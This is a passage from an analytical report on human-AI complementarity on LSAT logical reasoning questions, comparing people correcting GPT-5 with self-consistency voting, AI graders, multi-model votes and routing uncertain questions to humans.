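| GPT-5, ten older tests | 99.1% | over 100 | 0.4% |

On the official test, GPT-5 got one logical reasoning question wrong and 49 right. Someone with a 44 per cent chance of catching that error would gain 0.44 marks on average. They would score higher than GPT-5 alone, on average, only if they changed fewer than one in 110 of its right answers to wrong ones.

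In the 2021 study, people gave wrong answers to 17 per cent of the questions the AI got right. If they did the same with GPT-5 on the older questions, they would score about 82 per cent, 17 points below GPT-5 alone. They would probably make this mistake less often with an AI that was nearly always right and gave good reasons. But people in the first 2025 study still made it on at least 5 per cent of the questions GPT-4o got right, more than ten times the limit in the last row of the table.

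On the older tests, GPT-5 made six errors on 633 questions, so even a perfect partner would add less than one percentage point to its score. A gain that small is very hard to measure. Experimenters would need about 740 questions to find seven GPT-5 errors, while the 2021 classifier made seven errors on just 20 questions.

### When the answer key may be wrong

GPT-5 made only six errors, so a few wrong or debatable answer keys could distort the result. Suppose three of the 633 keys are wrong and GPT-5 answered those questions correctly. Three of its six recorded errors would then be correct answers. A person who reasoned perfectly would fix the three real errors and agree with GPT-5 on the other three, so their measured correction rate would be only 50 per cent.

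There is no sign that LSAT answer keys are often wrong. If a key were wrong, any model that answered the question correctly would normally be marked wrong, and GPT-5 disagreed with fewer than 1 per cent of the keys on the older tests. On the official test, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with all 50 logical reasoning keys. But when an AI disagrees with the key on only six questions, two or three wrong keys would make the correction rate almost meaningless. An expert would need to review each of those questions before anyone used them to measure how well people correct a leading chatbot.

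### Keeping the person's answer separate

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method in which a person and an AI answer separately, without the person seeing the AI's answer first. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

They simulated this method with existing data from ten sets of two-option tasks, such as spotting skin cancer, false headlines and fake videos. It beat ordinary AI advice on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who had seen the AI's advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person chose it 71 per cent of the time. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers less often (47 per cent of the time against 80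 per cent), but this mattered less because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

The method would not help average test takers to beat a leading chatbot. On a question with two options, it amounts to a majority vote between two people and the AI. The people change the outcome only when both disagree with the AI. If *p* is each person's chance of being right, *a* is the AI's, and all three make mistakes independently, the vote beats the AI alone only if

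(1 − *a*)*p*² > *a*(1 − *p*)²

For the method to improve on an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, each person would have to be right more than 91 per cent of the time. Two people who were each right 58 per cent of the time, like the unaided group in 2021, would reduce the score from 99 to about 82 per cent. These figures are only a guide because LSAT items have more than two options, but the method would probably need exceptionally good test takers.

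### An AI that checks itself

Experimenters usually base the AI's solo score on a single answer to each problem. But participants in the first 2025 study took about two minutes per problem, and in that time a chatbot could answer several times or a second AI could check its answer. A score that included these extra steps would be a fairer comparison for someone deciding whether working with the chatbot is worth a person's time.

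Ku also tested whether taking a model's most common answer over five runs raised its score. Readers can calculate from the published figures how many first answers this corrected, and how many it made wrong, on the 633 older logical reasoning questions.

| Model | First answer | Most common of five | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 99.2% | 11 of 16 | 0 of 617 |
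| Claude Opus 4 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 8 of 17 | 2 of 616 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 98.1% | 5 of 16 | 1 of 617 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 58.9% | 64.5% | 68 of 260 | 33 of 373 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 57.5% | 61.8% | 59 of 269 | 32 of 364 |

GPT-5's result probably overstates the benefit of repetition. It scored 99.1 per cent in a separate single run, so the first of these five runs may have been unlucky. Even so, taking the most common answer across the five runs corrected 69 per cent of the errors in the first run without making any correct answers wrong. No group of people in the LSAT experiments came close to that.

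The two small models are more relevant to those experiments because their accuracy is closer to that of the AIs that participants used. Repetition raised their scores by 4.3 and 5.5 points. In 2021, people beat the AI by 4.3 points. The AI in that experiment gave a fixed answer to each question, so repeated runs would not have helped it. But they might have helped GPT-4o in the 2025 studies, and the experimenters could check this using their existing 100 solo runs. If the most common answers scored higher than the average run, people with ChatGPT would have been even further behind the AI alone.

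Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can improve accuracy even more than repetition. With reasoning on, GPT-5 correctly answered 26 of the 30 older logical reasoning questions it had got wrong with reasoning off, and it missed only 2 of the 603 it had got right.

### A second AI as the checker

Ku also tried having a second AI check the first one's reasoning. He trained a copy of DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B to grade reasoning, using 209 LSAT questions with official explanations of why each option was right or wrong. The original model then answered each question on the official test five times, and the grader picked the answer with the best reasoning. This raised accuracy on the 50 logical reasoning questions from 52 per cent for a single answer to 62 per cent, while choosing the most common of the five answers gave 50 per cent. The gain was only five questions, so it could be partly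 luck, but the grader was a small model with very little training in grading.

Two strong models can also make different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking each got all 50 logical reasoning questions on the official test right in the runs shown above, so a majority vote among these two models and GPT-5 would have corrected GPT-5's one error. This example is too favourable because it uses two models already known to have perfect scores. A fair test would require choosing the models first and then giving them new questions.

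An AI gains more from working with a person than with a second AI only if the person's knowledge makes up for their lower accuracy, for example because they rarely make the same mistakes as the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2022 model by Steyvers and colleagues that sets out conditions under which a person and an AI outperform a team of several AIs. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* shows the value of making different mistakes in pairs of people and AIs that classified images. Pairs whose error correlation was below the paper's threshold gained 4.2 per cent on average, while the rest gained 0.3 per cent, which could be chance.

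No published experiment seems to compare a person working with an AI against two AIs on LSAT problems. The nearest comparison is in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which combined forecasts about business ventures. Adding the best human expert's forecasts to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. Only the pairing of Gemini 2.5 Pro with another model, GPT-5 Mini, did slightly better. However, the people and models did not talk to each other, and a forecaster cannot check a prediction the way a test taker can check an argument.

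### Giving people only the doubtful questions

Repeated runs could also help decide which questions a person should see. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work between people and AI came closer to synergy than those that did not. Hemmer and colleagues ran one of the few such experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. Their AI classified the images it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. Together they were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI alone and 67 per cent for people alone.

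On the older LSAT tests, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times to 93.4 per cent of the 633 logical reasoning questions, and its answers varied on the other 42 or so. Its most common answer was wrong on five of the 633. If all five were among those 42, a person who reviewed only the 42 could improve on GPT-5's score by correcting its wrong answers at more than 7.4 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. That is still demanding, but far easier than checking every answer, which would require a ratio of over 100.

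The real ratio would probably be higher, because the leading models usually repeat their errors in all five runs, and the person would never see those questions. If only two of the five errors were among the 42, the ratio would rise to 20, and a person could raise GPT-5's score by at most two questions out of 633.
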